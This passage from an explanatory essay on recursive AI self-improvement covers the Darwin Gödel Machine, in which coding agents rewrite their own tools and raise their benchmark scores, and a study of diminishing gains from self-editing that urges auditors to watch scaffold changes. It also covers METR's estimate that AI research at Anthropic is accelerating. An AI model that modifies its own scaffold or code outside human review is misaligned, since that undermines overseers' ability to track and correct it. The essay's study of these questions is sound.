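AIXI's computation takes no time, so each generation lasts only as long as the wait for its next useful observation. If tests have a minimum duration, as in Luuk's model of discovery, infinitely many generations would take infinite time. Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error also limits the gains from better prediction.

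Neither condition holds by definition for people or present AI systems. They have limited knowledge and computation, so they can still improve, but nobody knows how large the later gains will be. Physical limits probably make the total gain finite and set a minimum generation time. Only evidence from real systems can show how far away those limits are.

### An agent that rewrites its own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help, provides some of that evidence. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent, which examines its test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code without changing the language model.

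After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One new feature let the agent view part of a file instead of all of it. Another let it make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best.

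Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. The agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The full system, in which improved agents made the next improvements, did better, and this difference is the experiment's best evidence for a recursive loop.

The best agent's tools also helped other models, so the gains didn't come only from working around one model's quirks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the SWE-bench run, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

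One run took about two weeks, running two iterations at a time, or roughly eight hours per iteration. We can't tell from the percentages whether the gains could add up without limit, because a score that starts at 20% can rise by at most 80 points. Zhang and colleagues say that the fixed model limits what their system can do, and they leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

The experiment also can't show what a perfectly informed optimiser would do, because the agents had to try each feature to find out whether it helped. It measured how quickly one system learned about coding tools.

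### When self-editing levels off

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that gains below a fixed ceiling must shrink to zero, and ask when agents with frozen models reach that point. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the surrounding software, or scaffold, to a workshop. A better scaffold lets the same model do more, but only up to a limit set by the model.

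If an agent can make only a fixed set of changes, its gains eventually run out, but that set may grow if the agent can rewrite its scaffold. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program separately, then use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. Its progress could speed up for a while with no change to the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that safety auditors should therefore watch for scaffold changes as well as new training.

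The experiment measured the gains from revision by giving agents 55 real software problems. Each agent made a first attempt and could then revise it three times. The figures are the average rise in the best score so far, in percentage points.

| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet, the stronger model | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

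The gains shrink, as the theorem predicts, but this could also have causes other than a ceiling. Problems that are already solved count as zero gain in the average, and the remaining ones are harder. The agents also stopped as soon as a solution passed, so the effect of further revisions is unknown.

The same analysis examined 401 sessions in which programmers worked with AI at a software company. In 70 per cent of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code altered fell as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed show the same pattern. On average, each change was about 77 per cent as large as the previous one in the AI sessions and 86 per cent as large in the human ones. People often make big changes first and polish afterwards, which can explain the decline without a ceiling on improvement.

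To find out whether scaffolds matter, you would have to keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time and see whether the agent could solve problems it couldn't solve before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose this experiment but haven't run it. They cite one related result from Xue and Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process. This approach beat other methods with a strong model but did worse than them with a medium one.

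These measurements can't test an optimiser that starts at the ceiling, because the agents started far below it. They also don't cover systems that can change their own standards of improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found that nearly all of its 1,250 papers study improvement against a fixed outside test, a kind of improvement that tends to converge, and that very few study systems that also rewrite the test.

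### Faster research at Anthropic

Leading AI companies can change the model as well as the scaffold. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

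METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true ratio were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

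The figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted much of it before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the redactions cover more than half of the evidence its staff found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

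Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes far more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capabilities depend on computing power and on algorithms. If each had contributed half of the growth and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

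Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the help needed keeps rising. Cotra settles on a speed-up of roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff put theirs at about twelve. A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does in one day what used to take ten, which is more useful than adding nine colleagues who would have to coordinate.

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and calculates that extrapolating it naively gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also takes this seriously. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

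The same measurements also fit much slower futures. If progress stayed at twice its old rate, five years would bring as much progress as ten years used to. If the rate instead doubled every year, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old one, the same five years would bring 62 years' worth. Both futures look the same in the first year. More generally, Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth has a singularity, because both conditions in his theorem concern the whole future of the loop.

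Even a lasting speed-up with no further acceleration could be dangerous. In Ord's example, AI research runs ten times as fast as it would with people alone, and so produces a decade of progress each year.

METR's findings do not apply directly to the perfectly informed optimiser, because they concern researchers and models that still have to run experiments and work with limited computing power.

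Knowing how long each generation takes, and whether that time is falling, would help us judge how explosive the process could become. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report these times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If a new model always takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year. Ability would then grow 16-fold in a year if each generation doubled it, and 10,000-fold if each generation multiplied it by ten.
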